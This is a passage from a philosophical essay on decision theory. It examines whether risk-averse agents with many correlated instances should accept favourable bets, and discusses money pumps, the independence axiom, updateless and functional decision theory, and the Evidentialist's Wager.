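| 0.10 | 47 | 3 | 82 |
| 1/9 | 50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.25 | 75 | −25 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 150 | −100 | no number is enough |

More cautious agents refuse at lower correlations. An agent that subtracts k standard deviations refuses however many instances there are once ρ reaches 1/(9k²), which is about 0.028 for k = 2 and 0.012 for k = 3. Correlations this small would be hard to notice in a handful of results, but they can determine whether an agent with a million instances accepts the bet.

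The figure of 1/9, however, applies only to the rule of subtracting a standard deviation, which is crude. Suppose the coins are all biased in the same direction, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 2/3 for every instance or 1/3 for every instance. The correlation between outcomes is then 1/9. With a great many instances, the average result will be close to either a $100 gain or zero. Neither result is much to fear, but the agent that subtracts a standard deviation still refuses. The REU agent with r(p) = p² values the prospect at nearly $25 per instance and accepts. With two equally likely biases of this kind, ρ must be at least 4/9 for the REU agent to refuse no matter how many bets there are, as when the chance of winning is either 5/6 or 1/6.

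Bets can be perfectly correlated even when the instances making them share no coin and are far apart. Suppose each instance wins if a particular digit of π is even, and the digit lies far beyond any that people have computed. An agent that cannot calculate it may reasonably give even and odd the same probability, so a single bet looks exactly like a bet that a die will land on an even number. If each instance rolled its own die, the outcomes would be independent. But π has the same digits everywhere, so either every instance wins or every instance loses. A trillion such bets therefore have the same spread relative to their mean as one, and every agent in the earlier comparison of rules that refused one standard bet also refuses the trillion.

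Ulam's condition that the player can choose his side would change this. Suppose each instance may bet on odd or even at two-to-one odds. Instances that choose by the same reasoning will all choose the same side, but each could toss its own coin to decide. Whatever the digit is, each instance then has a separate even chance of being right, so the bets become independent. If the instances can tell themselves apart by room number, half of them could bet on odd and half on even. Every pair would then win $200 and lose $100, for a certain gain of $100. Most real risks do not offer both sides at favourable odds. A doctor who may use a promising treatment, for example, can't usually find someone who will pay just as well if it fails.

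### Dependence that fades with distance

In "Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?", Wilkinson acknowledges the problem that a rescue method that works for one agent will tend to work for the others. His answer relies on a law of large numbers for dependent trials, which Sergei Bernstein published in 1927. The average of many such trials approaches the mean if their variance is bounded and the covariance between two trials tends to zero as they get further apart. Wilkinson thinks both conditions are highly plausible. The outcome of one person's choice should be weaker evidence about other outcomes the further away they are.

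When dependence does fade, a cautious agent usually needs only more instances. If the instances form a long row, and the correlation between outcomes is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 for those two places apart, 0.729 for those three places apart, and so on, the agent that subtracts one standard deviation needs 161 instances instead of ten. In the infinite case, Wilkinson needs a stronger result, because the appeal to dominance requires the better option to come out ahead with probability 1. Bernstein's law in its usual form implies only that a large gap between the average and the mean becomes ever less likely. Probability 1 also requires the dependence to fade quickly enough.

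The more serious problem is that some facts are the same everywhere. A digit of π is an extreme case, but whether a treatment works may also depend on chemistry that does not vary between galaxies. Zhao notes that moral uncertainty has the same structure, since the moral theory that is true on one occasion is also true on the next. Zhao therefore does not extend the long-run argument to moral uncertainty. Instances of one decision procedure may also share errors of judgement. If they reason in the same way from the same information, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

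We can analyze such a common factor by considering each of its possible values separately. If the remaining uncertainty is independent across instances once the value is fixed, it averages out over many instances, leaving only the uncertainty about the factor itself. An agent with a great many instances then faces something very close to a single gamble on the factor, at enormous stakes, and its attitude to risk matters as much as it would for one person with one bet.

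Suppose the standard bets look honest to every instance, but there is a probability q that they are all the same swindle, in which case every accepted bet loses $100. If they are honest, the average result approaches a gain of $50 per bet. An agent that maximises expected value refuses when q is above one third. With r(p) = p², the REU agent refuses any number of bets when q is above about 18%, and the agent that subtracts one standard deviation does so when q is above about 7%. This last agent therefore refuses even a million bets that it is 90% sure are honest, although they are favourable on average.

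Wilkinson could reply that few of the relevant choosers depend on any one fact. His argument counts everyone who faces similar stakes and probabilities, and most of them will be trying different methods against different dangers, so the factors they share may be weak. Suppose a share s of the instances bet on the same digit of π and the others roll separate dice. As the number of instances grows, the standard deviation per instance approaches 150s dollars, so with enough instances, the agent that subtracts one standard deviation accepts if s is below one third. This reply is less convincing if the agent counts only exact instances of its own procedure with the same information. Their decisions are the most firmly tied to its own, and they are also the most likely to have overlooked the same thing.

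A common factor can also defeat the dominance argument in an infinite universe. If there is no swindle, the world where every instance accepts is better with probability 1, but if there is one, that world is worse. Accepting is certain to turn out better only if it has the higher mean under every possible value of the factor. Otherwise the agent has to weigh a chance of an infinite gain against a chance of an infinite loss, and Expansionism doesn't provide the values needed to do this because it only ranks worlds.

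## The case that choosing policies frees an agent from expected utility

An agent whose instances all bet on the same unknown fact must still rely on its own attitude to risk, so it matters whether that attitude can reasonably violate the independence axiom. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not settle this, because it describes how agents that satisfy the axioms behave. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, it does not state that other agents are liable to choose strategies that leave them worse off. That claim needs a separate argument, usually the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

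Several writers on logical decision theory think that money pumps fail against an agent that picks one policy at the start and keeps to it, because a pump can exploit an agent that violates the independence axiom only if the agent chooses again partway through. If they are right, an updateless agent has less reason than other agents to maximise expected utility, even though Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares all wrote their theories in terms of it.

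### A money pump for Allais's preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility with arguments of this kind. He requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. His pump against violators of independence, which follows one by the economist Peter Hammond, works on an agent with Allais's preferences. Take the REU agent with r(p) = p² and square-root utility, which makes Allais's choices. It has a claim to $1 million, and a trader explains what will happen:

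1. The trader offers to settle the claim at once for a fee of $10,000. If the agent accepts, it receives $990,000 and the game ends.
2. If the agent declines, there is a random draw. With probability 89%, the agent simply receives its $1 million.
3. With probability 11%, the trader offers a free swap before paying. The agent can keep the $1 million or exchange it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

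The agent has three policies. The table gives their values at the outset, on a scale where $1 million for certain is worth 1.

| Policy | Result | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $990,000 for certain | 0.995 |
| Decline the fee and keep the million | $1 million for certain | 1 |
| Decline the fee and swap if possible | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 0.992 |

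An agent that decides afresh at each step first works out what it would do about the swap, when only the million and the gamble remain. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × √5, or about 1.85, so the agent would swap. Declining the fee would therefore leave it with the lottery worth 0.992, so it prefers to pay, and would pay up to about $15,000 for a million it could have had for nothing.

An agent that keeps to its policy compares all three and chooses to decline the fee and keep the million, so it refuses if the trader then offers the swap.

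Some people with Allais's preferences would keep the million at the last step even if they were deciding afresh. A similar money pump, in which the 89% branch pays nothing, works on them. They start with a 10% chance of $5 million, foresee that they would exchange it for a safe million if the draw went well, and pay to prevent the exchange.

An agent that keeps to its best policy never ends up with one that leaves it with less money than another policy however events turn out, because any sensible rule ranks such a policy lower. But the rule does have to be sensible. An agent that ranks options by their mean minus a standard deviation would pay to avoid a free lottery ticket, even in a single choice.

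### Choosing only once

The independence axiom is plausible partly because only one of the possible outcomes will happen, so it seems that what an agent wants if a coin lands heads shouldn't depend on what it would have received on tails. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009) notes that this reasoning fails when an agent is uncertain about where it is in the world, because the outcomes at the other locations happen too.

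In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine. If each vaccine has an independent 50% chance of working, pressing A or B succeeds half the time, while pressing C succeeds three times in four. From inside the room, pressing C looks like an even chance of getting either vaccine. You value the two vaccines equally, so the axiom seems to imply that C is no better than A or B, yet C is clearly the best choice.

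The independence axiom still holds if an outcome describes what happens to both people. An expected-utility maximiser then presses C, although, as Dai observes, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. The game is therefore a reason to value results across all locations together, as instances do when they care about their total winnings. It doesn't show that an agent that values results this way may violate independence.

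In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, and that an agent should consider whole strategies so that it makes only one decision. Dai published UDT two months later and has since written that it came partly from this discussion. *Towards a New Decision Theory* formulates UDT in a way that allows an agent to violate the axiom. The agent's utility function applies to a list of histories, one for each program that might describe the world. The agent can replace this function with an average of separate utilities only if what it wants in one program does not depend on what happens in the others. If the two sides of a coin count as two programs, the standard bet is the pair (200, −100), and an agent may give that pair any value, including −100. The formulation uses expected utility only for uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai called that use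 a placeholder. In March 2026, Dai wrote that what should replace it was, as far as Dai knew, still an open problem.

Armstrong came to a similar view while defending the median rule, which violates both independence and continuity. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, he calls the choice of a single policy for a whole life an "ultra-choice". He thinks this avoids the problem: "Since you're making a single choice, independence doesn't apply." He confirmed to a reader that he meant something like UDT with medians. The reader thought such an agent would be hard to analyse, which makes it difficult to find its faults or defend its supposed advantages.

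The axiom still applies to the agent's preferences, because a ranking of policies can violate it even if the agent never chooses twice. But the agent avoids a later choice in which the violation would cost it money. Nesov gives a more careful version of this argument in the discussion under *Confusions About Arguments From Expected Utility Maximisation*. Nesov argues that decisions can be coherent only with other decisions, and an agent that picks a policy makes just one. To test its coherence, we would have to ask what it would choose if someone suddenly prohibited most of its policies. Nesov regards the lack of an idea of coherence as a flaw in the updateless approach, because a decision theory needs one, and does not conclude that expected utility is a mistake.

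### Caring about what did not happen

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, does call expected utility a mistake. He wrote in the same discussion, in December 2022, that every argument he knows for it assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. An updateless agent still cares about them, which is why Dai's agent hands over $100 on heads for the sake of what happens on tails. Garrabrant sees no good argument that such an agent must satisfy independence. It could take any complete ranking of lotteries, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and pick the policy whose lottery ranks highest. He claims only that a rational agent need not have a utility function.

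His own alternative, geometric rationality, is for an agent with several sets of preferences, such as a couple or a person with conflicting aims. The agent calculates each lottery's expected utility under each set and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the results. With two equally weighted sets, this is the same as ranking lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities. The product is small if either expected utility is small, so the rule favours lotteries that leave neither side badly off.

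Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Suppose Bob's utility is 10 for California, 5 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta, and Alice's is 3, 3 and 5 respectively. They choose the option with the highest product of their utilities. Between Boston and Atlanta, they choose Boston, because 5 × 3 = 15 is more than 2 × 5 = 10. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. If they plan on Boston otherwise, his expected utility is 9 and hers is 3, with a product of 27. If they plan on Atlanta otherwise, the figures are 8.4 and 3.4, with a product of about 28.6. They therefore plan on Atlanta, which violates independence.

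Suppose Bob doesn't get the job and someone offers to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. A couple that made a fresh decision at that point would accept, but Garrabrant's couple declines because Bob's interests did so well in the possible worlds where he got the job.

One objection is that the couple may care about having lost a job offer. Moving to Boston afterwards would then be a different outcome from moving there when no job was ever in prospect, and the axiom would not forbid their choices. Another is that both might be better off if Bob compensated Alice for moving to Boston, though Garrabrant assumes he cannot. In any case, the example has little bearing on instances that all care about the same total. They have only one set of preferences, so there is nothing to average and geometric rationality reduces to expected utility.

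*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more direct reason to care about what did not happen. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and, whichever way it lands, asks the agent for a trivial sum. The agent suffers a large loss if it would have refused had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only the side it sees refuses either way and so always suffers the large loss, while an agent that pays either way loses only the trivial sum. But an updateless agent that maximises expected utility also pays, so the case supports choosing policies but is not evidence against the axiom.

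### Hammond's two conditions

The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* builds on a result that Hammond published in 1988, which showed that two conditions on choices over time together imply independence. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out its plans. The second is consequentialism, which here means that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. The post argues that dynamic consistency is enough to prevent exploitation, so an agent can safely give up consequentialism, and independence with it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990.

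At first, the post also claimed that an agent could escape money pumps by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that such an agent can still pay for what it could have kept for free, and the author corrected the post. The agent that pays the trader's $10,000 fee makes this mistake. It pays because it correctly predicts that it would swap.

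Another commenter doubted that UDT violates independence at all. Dai's agent is maximising expected utility over policies when it hands over $100, though this may look like a violation. The commenter seems right about UDT as Dai applied it to that case. An agent that chooses policies can violate independence but doesn't have to.

A third commenter asked why giving up consequentialism is any better than being open to a money pump, since both leave the agent with less than it could have had. The loss can be large. If an agent reaches the swap offer and keeps its million, it turns down a gamble that, considered by itself, it would value as highly as $3.4 million for certain.

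In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, written to prepare for a series on updateless reasoning, Fallenstein defends the axiom for an agent that chooses among complete plans, so the defence does not depend on the agent choosing twice. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive to the agent, and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should find the plan more attractive before it knows the result. This premise is very like Event-Wise Dominance, the condition that Stefánsson thinks defenders of risk aversion should reject. Choosing policies neither answers Fallenstein's argument nor strengthens it.

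### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once someone explains how an agent is supposed to stay resolute. An example is the agent that planned to keep its million and now has the chance to swap.

The agent might prefer the gamble and keep the million anyway, but Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's own preference at the moment of choice. Alternatively, adopting the plan might have changed the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers the million. It then escaped the pump by replacing its original preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. Or adopting the plan might have made the agent unable to swap. But then it had an extra option at the start, to bind itself, that the trader's offers did not include. If they had included it, the trader could have charged for it.

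The agent might also keep the million because it cares about sticking to its plans. Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan is no reason to follow it, just as money already spent is no reason to continue with a project. He also considers an agent that follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, but that rule wouldn't help here, because the agent prefers to swap.

Most of these objections assume that an agent adopts a plan at some moment and would otherwise want to depart from it. An agent that never updates has no such moment, because it ranks policies by its initial probabilities and uses the same ranking at every step. When the trader offers the swap, the agent still gives 89% weight to the branch where it receives its money, so it prefers the policy of keeping the million. It does not act against its preferences, change them or lose the ability to swap. The objections have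 more force against an agent that becomes updateless only after hearing the trader's offers, because the trader could charge it for the change.

However, Gustafsson's pumps also rely on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. An updateless agent rejects this principle. Gustafsson can ask why the agent should care about an outcome that had an 89% chance but that it knows did not occur.

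Gustafsson considers a possible counterexample from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child receives the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. This preference seems to depend on the branch where Benjamin would have won. Gustafsson answers that it depends only on the outcome, because receiving a treat fairly is a different outcome from receiving it unfairly.

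An agent that cares only about money can't give the same explanation, since $1 million is the same outcome however the draw might have gone. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) that a money pump needs the same outcome to appear at several points in the decision tree, which may be impossible if outcomes include everything an agent might care about. Schwarz therefore suggests testing a decision rule on an agent that cares only about money. If the rule leads that agent into an avoidable loss, it is probably not the right rule for anyone. Instances that care only about total winnings are such agents, so they can't escape a pump by redescribing the outcomes, though they can still escape it by sticking to a policy.

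The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent may care about possibilities it knows are not real. Someone who would hand over the $100 in Dai's example already thinks it may, and has no reason to worry about Gustafsson's pump. The pump is still a good argument for independence for someone who would keep the $100.

With many instances, the other branches may be real. If a hundred instances each meet the trader and have separate draws, about 89 of them will receive their million without any offer to swap. An instance that cares about the total across instances has an ordinary reason to consider those results, because they are part of that total.

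### Agreement with expected value in practice

An agent that chooses policies may rank whole distributions of results however it likes, but Armstrong's theorem applies to these rankings too, because it does not assume the independence axiom. An agent can therefore violate the axiom and still value many independent bets at close to their mean.

Two instances are enough to make the agent in the money pump prefer the policy of swapping, which also has the higher expected value. Suppose that each instance has a claim to $1 million, their draws are separate, and both care about the total. If both keep the million, the total is worth √2, or about 1.414. If both swap whenever they can, the total ranges from nothing to $10 million and is worth about 1.437. An instance that decided afresh when the trader offered the swap would also accept it. Because the plan and the later choice agree, neither an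 agent that chooses policies nor one that decides afresh pays the fee.

An agent that keeps to a policy also finds it harder to stay cautious over a single life. For example, a cautious agent refuses a hundred successive standard bets when it considers them one at a time, but it would rather accept all of them than none. Someone who defends risk aversion by appealing to resolute choice therefore avoids the money pumps but loses much of the caution they wanted to defend.

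The freedom to violate independence matters more when the outcomes are correlated. If one draw determines the outcome for all n instances, every possible total is n times what a single agent would receive. With square-root utility, this multiplies the value of all three policies by √n, so their ranking stays the same. The agent prefers the certain million for each instance however many instances it has. No instance pays the trader if the agent keeps its policy, but if it decides afresh, every instance pays the fee and would pay up to about $15,000.

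## Which other choosers count

The agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean refuses the standard bet if it is choosing for eight instances and accepts if it is choosing for ten, so it needs to know which other choosers count as instances. Even decision theories that agree about exact copies disagree about people who merely think alike, and logical decision theorists have no agreed test for whether two procedures are the same.

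### A weak test and a strict one

An evidential decision theorist counts anyone whose choice correlates with their own, however weakly. If a cautious woman accepts a bet, that is some evidence that her equally cautious sister would accept it too, so an evidential theorist counts the sister. FDT's test is stricter, and Soares and Levinstein would count the sister only if the two women's brains compute the same function. No two people's brains are likely to match exactly.

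In an infinite universe, the stricter test makes little difference, because there are infinitely many exact duplicates too. In a finite universe, it can determine whether there are enough correlated choosers to change the agent's choice. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. The REU agent needs about 16,500 fully correlated choosers before it prefers the roulette gamble to the certain rescue, or about one in 600 billion of those people. Loose resemblance could easily be that common. But if a decision depended on 100 independent yes-or-no features of a person, only about one person in 10³⁰ would share them all, and 10¹⁶ lives would almost certainly not include a second instance.

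### Partly correlated choosers

Wilkinson argues that weak correlation is enough for an evidential theorist. Suppose a fraction m of n choosers are only partly correlated with the agent, and each of them takes the same option as the agent with probability p > 1/2. The agent then evaluates an option as (1 − m)n repetitions of that option, plus mn repetitions of a lottery that gives that option with probability p and the other option otherwise. Choosing the option with the higher mean is still evidence that more people choose it, so the earlier reasoning about large numbers applies.

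Suppose there are a thousand other choosers, and each accepts the standard bet with probability 50.5% if the agent accepts and 49.5% if it refuses. Accepting raises the mean total by $550, of which $50 comes from the agent's own bet and $500 from the ten extra people expected to accept. The standard deviation rises by only about $36, from $3,430 to $3,466, because about half of the others will bet in either case. The agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean therefore accepts. It would accept even without any correlation, because its own bet would then add $50 to the mean and only about $3 to the standard deviation. When correlation is weak, uncertainty about what the others will do may be a more important reason to accept than the correlation itself.

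Like Wilkinson's, this calculation assumes that the others decide independently of one another once the agent's own choice is known. Suppose instead that an unknown common cause makes them all accept or all refuse. Even if the agent accepted, there would be a 49.5% chance that everyone else would refuse. Accepting would no longer be certain to lead to the better world, even in an infinite universe, so the appeal to dominance would fail.

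### Anti-correlated choosers

A chooser is anti-correlated with the agent if the agent taking an option makes that chooser less likely to take it. Someone who refuses every bet whatever the agent does is uncorrelated. Wilkinson argues that anti-correlated choosers do not undermine his conclusion as long as they are a minority. The table shows the position of an agent that subtracts one standard deviation when there are 100 choosers, including itself, and each is either perfectly correlated or perfectly anti-correlated with it.

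| Anti-correlated choosers | Bets if the agent accepts | Value of accepting | Bets if the agent refuses | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | 2,451 | 25 | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,439 | 50 | 1,439 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,051 | 60 | 1,838 |

With 60 anti-correlated choosers, both the agent and one that maximises expected value should refuse, because refusing is a sign that more people will take a favourable bet.

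A minority of anti-correlated choosers can make a cautious agent accept a bet it would otherwise refuse. With eight choosers who all act alike, the agent refuses. If two of the eight are anti-correlated, refusing no longer avoids the risk, because those two bet when the agent refuses. Refusing then leads to two bets, worth −112 dollars to the agent, while accepting leads to six, worth −67 dollars, so the agent accepts.

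Wilkinson argues by induction that anti-correlated choosers are a minority. Each of us knows many people whose preferences and ways of reasoning are fairly similar to ours. They often choose differently from us, but our choosing an option is not usually a sign that they will reject it. He says we should expect the same of agents we have not met, since otherwise we would be in a surprisingly special position. MacAskill and colleagues make the same inference and add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. Someone who rejects the induction should therefore expect anti-correlated choosers to be well in the majority, and act accordingly.

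This is weak induction. Everyone we know lives on one planet and shares our ancestry, so they are a poor sample of the agents in a large universe. But arithmetic supports much the same conclusion. Suppose choosers are split 60/40 into two groups, and each group always does the opposite of the other. Only members of the smaller group act differently from most choosers. An agent that doesn't know which group it is in should expect 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of choosers to act as it does, and this figure is never below half, whatever the split. So an agent needs a specific reason to think that most others are anti-correlated with it.

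This is enough for an agent that weighs probabilities, but not for the dominance argument. If the agent is 60% confident that it belongs to the larger group, accepting has a 60% chance of being infinitely better and a 40% chance of being infinitely worse. The infinite version of Wilkinson's argument therefore requires near-certainty that anti-correlated choosers are a minority, and neither the induction nor the arithmetic provides that.

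### Supposing that a function had a different output

To count its instances, an FDT agent has to suppose that its function outputs "accept". If the function actually outputs "refuse", that supposition is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that we have no good model of how to reason with counterpossibles. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. It would then be true both that a million copies would accept if the function output "accept" and that none would, so n would have no definite value.

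Schwarz also asks which other facts stay fixed. Suppose half of the instances are offered the standard bet and the other half are offered a bet that pays $199 instead of $200. If the function's output for the second bet stays fixed, the agent is choosing for half of the instances. If that output changes too, the agent is choosing for all of them, but it may accept one bet because of the advantages of accepting the other.

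Counting more instances can also leave an agent worse off. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist in his place would not count the father's choice and would have a better life.

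In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies that most agents can avoid impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one fixed function or to whichever function the agent runs. A fixed function could not have had a different output, but the agent could have run a different function. Only an agent that is certain which function it runs has to suppose something impossible. Few people have that certainty, though an artificial agent that can read its own source code might. Schwarz similarly suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

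Kocurek's reading still gives FDT's usual answer in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction would follow whichever function the agent ran. But it may remove nearly all the instances that the argument from a large universe relies on. A duplicate in another galaxy came about independently of the agent. If the agent had run a different function, the duplicate would presumably still have run the original one, just as replacing a calculator in Mongolia would not change one on Neptune. Copies made from the agent would still count, since they would have inherited the difference. An FDT agent that relies on distant duplicates therefore still seems to need the impossible supposition.

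Kocurek proposes that agents that do need it treat a counterpossible as a temporary change in what their own terms mean. This also answers Schwarz's worry that probabilities revised in this way would break the rules of probability. But only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that which ones are reasonable depends on context. Abram Demski, who works on UDT, compares logical counterfactuals to a person's probabilities, which are also subjective. If Demski is right, two agents could count different numbers of instances without either making a mistake.

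### When two procedures are the same

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign users give the sign its usual meaning, but the same function in different notation if they use it to mark positive numbers.

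The ambiguity is less of a problem for bets than it first appears, because a machine either places a bet or does not, whatever its symbols mean. The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) makes a similar argument. It treats two processes as equivalent if someone can build and check a map between their inputs and outputs, and the map only has to cover the relevant part. For example, two negotiators from the same culture may be equivalent only in how they respond to a low offer.

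MacAskill also points out that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, an agent supposing that its algorithm gave a different output might also have to suppose that the economy was different. An agent using the pragmatic version of FDT ignores any match it cannot identify and use, weights each match by the probability that it is real, and follows causal decision theory when it finds no useful match.

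This makes being an instance a matter of degree. Suppose an agent gives probability w to a thousand distant choosers matching its procedure, and otherwise expects them all to refuse. At w = 10%, the REU agent with r(p) = p² values accepting the standard bet at about $460. The agent that subtracts one standard deviation accepts only when w exceeds a threshold slightly above one half, because its rule penalises a small chance of a large gain, as it did with the free lottery ticket.

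Weighting also helps with another of MacAskill's objections, that a tiny physical change in some process could suddenly turn it into an instance and reverse FDT's recommendation. If w rises gradually, the value of accepting does too, and the agent changes its choice only when that value passes zero. Demski notes in comments on MacAskill's critique that every theory has such switches, because a small change in two options' values can always reverse their order.

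People can also choose alike without running the same algorithm. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. An evidential theorist from Scotland counts other Scots, while an FDT agent seems to have no reason to. Demski thinks an FDT agent might count some of them. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain one Scot's choice. If that Scot had chosen differently, the other readers might well have too.

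### A test based on proofs

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post circulating by March 2026, proposes a more formal test. It treats each agent's choice as a logical fact and calls two such facts dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately. For example, to prove that two exact copies accept, one can work through their procedure once and add that both run it. The post extends the test to informal arguments, because people become confident of many mathematical facts without a proof.

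The test alone doesn't determine how many other choosers count. Almost any two computations share some structure, if only the rules of arithmetic, so an agent would need to decide how much is enough. The test also doesn't distinguish choosers that do the same as the agent from choosers that do the opposite. A commenter asked whether it could detect negative dependence, and another replied that a proof of one fact can never make a second fact harder to prove. If one agent always does the opposite of another, a proof that the first takes a bet is most of a proof that the second refuses it, so their choices share as much structure as the choices of two copies.

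The post uses dependence to draw a graph in which some logical facts determine others. One begins with an intuitive guess at the arrows and revises it until the probabilities fit. To evaluate an option, the agent forgets anything it has observed about facts that depend on its own decision, then sets the node for that decision. It must also choose whether to cut the arrows that lead into the node. Suppose the agent's procedure and another agent's different procedure both depend on whether a certain argument is sound. If the agent cuts the arrows, its decision is no evidence about the argument, and so none about the other procedure. If it leaves them, accepting is evidence that the argument is sound and that the other agent will accept too.

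The post's best guess is to cut them, but it leaves the alternative open. According to the post, an agent that keeps them is more likely to cooperate with distant agents because its choice is evidence about theirs, an idea known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a finite universe, this detail of the graph could determine whether there are a handful of instances or a great many.

### Choosers who have never met the argument

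Suppose an agent would have refused the standard bet but accepts it after working through the argument about correlated instances. Most similar agents elsewhere may never have encountered that argument, in which case the first agent's choice may be only weakly correlated with theirs.

Exact duplicates clearly count, because they have the same memories and have worked through the same argument. Agents who are merely similar are a harder case. Wilkinson counts them because one person's choice is evidence of how others with the same desires respond to those desires. But if an agent accepts a bet only because of an argument, the choice is poor evidence about people who have not heard that argument. "Pragmatic FDT" gives the example of Scots who realise that a predictor looks only at nationality. This reasoning leads them to start taking both boxes, so their choices no longer correlate with the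 prediction, which still reflects what Scots generally do.

The same is true of a logical agent that treats the argument as part of its input. Its function may output "accept" for agents who know the argument and "refuse" for those who do not. The agent should then count only those who know the argument or would work it out before choosing. If that is one in a thousand similar agents, the agent that subtracts a standard deviation needs about 10,000 similar agents, instead of ten, to accept the standard bet. The REU agent needs about 16.5 million to accept the roulette gamble. In an infinite universe, any fixed share above zero is still infinitely many agents.

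However, the argument does not defeat itself, because those who know it are still choosing between all accepting and all refusing, and can treat everyone else's choices as fixed. There may also be more of them than expected. According to MacAskill and colleagues, three of their paper's five authors had independently discovered its central argument, which MacAskill also came up with. But these people have very similar interests, so this is only slight evidence about anyone else.

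### The Evidentialist's Wager

An altruist may not know whether to count other choosers at all. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that the altruist should usually act on the theory that counts them, even if the altruist thinks that theory is probably false, because more is at stake if it is true.

The paper's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine. One box contains a single dose of a life-saving cure. The second contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the altruist to take only that box, and otherwise none. By evidential reasoning, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. By causal reasoning, taking both saves exactly one more life. Suppose the altruist has 99% confidence in causal decision theory and 1% in evidential decision theory, and weights the difference in lives under each theory by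 their confidence in it. They then take both boxes, because the weighted advantage of doing so is 0.99 lives, compared with 0.088 for taking only the second.

Other choosers raise the stakes for the evidential theory but not for the causal one. To change the verdict, they must multiply the evidential stakes by 11.25. If the altruist's choice makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues say the same reasoning applies to someone unsure between causal decision theory and FDT, although fewer choosers may pass FDT's stricter test.

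The wager has a large effect on the roulette case. The REU agent regards the gamble as about 0.97 lives worse than saving one person for certain if only its own rescue counts, but about 23,500 lives better if it is choosing for a million people. If it weights each theory by its probability, it should gamble when it gives the evidential theory a probability above about 1 in 24,000. But an agent that squares the probability of doing better in other choices might also square it here, since uncertainty about decision theory does not average out over many rescues. It would then need a probability of about 1 in 156. With fewer than 16,500 choosers, this agent should choose the certain rescue under both theories, so the wager has no effect.

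The main objection is that hedging between theories may be wrong. On a rival view, called My Favourite Theory, people should follow the theory they find most probable. Someone who is unsure whether to hedge needs a further theory to decide, and may be unsure about that theory too, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues regard this regress as a major challenge and assume it has a solution. If My Favourite Theory is right, a cautious person who is 90% confident in causal decision theory should treat everyone else's choices as fixed, even if, on evidential decision theory, they would in effect be choosing for a trillion people.

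## Whose winnings are added, and at what odds to bet

After deciding which choosers to count, an agent must also decide how much it values their winnings. Most of the calculations so far assumed that each instance values the total winnings of all instances. An instance that cares only about its own money can still refuse the standard bet, even if its choice determines those of a trillion others, because their coin flips don't affect the spread of its own results. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copy's choice changes the agent's own payoff.

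### The utility of a sum and the sum of utilities

Suppose each of n instances has $150 and utility u(w) = ln w, where w is its own wealth. If an instance refuses the standard bet, its utility is ln 150, or about 5.011. If it accepts, it ends up with $350 or $50, and its expected utility is ½ ln 350 + ½ ln 50, or about 4.885. A selfish instance therefore refuses, whatever the others do.

An unselfish instance could add up everyone's utilities, or it could add up everyone's money and take the utility of the total:

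Sum of utilities: u(w₁) + u(w₂) + … + u(wₙ)

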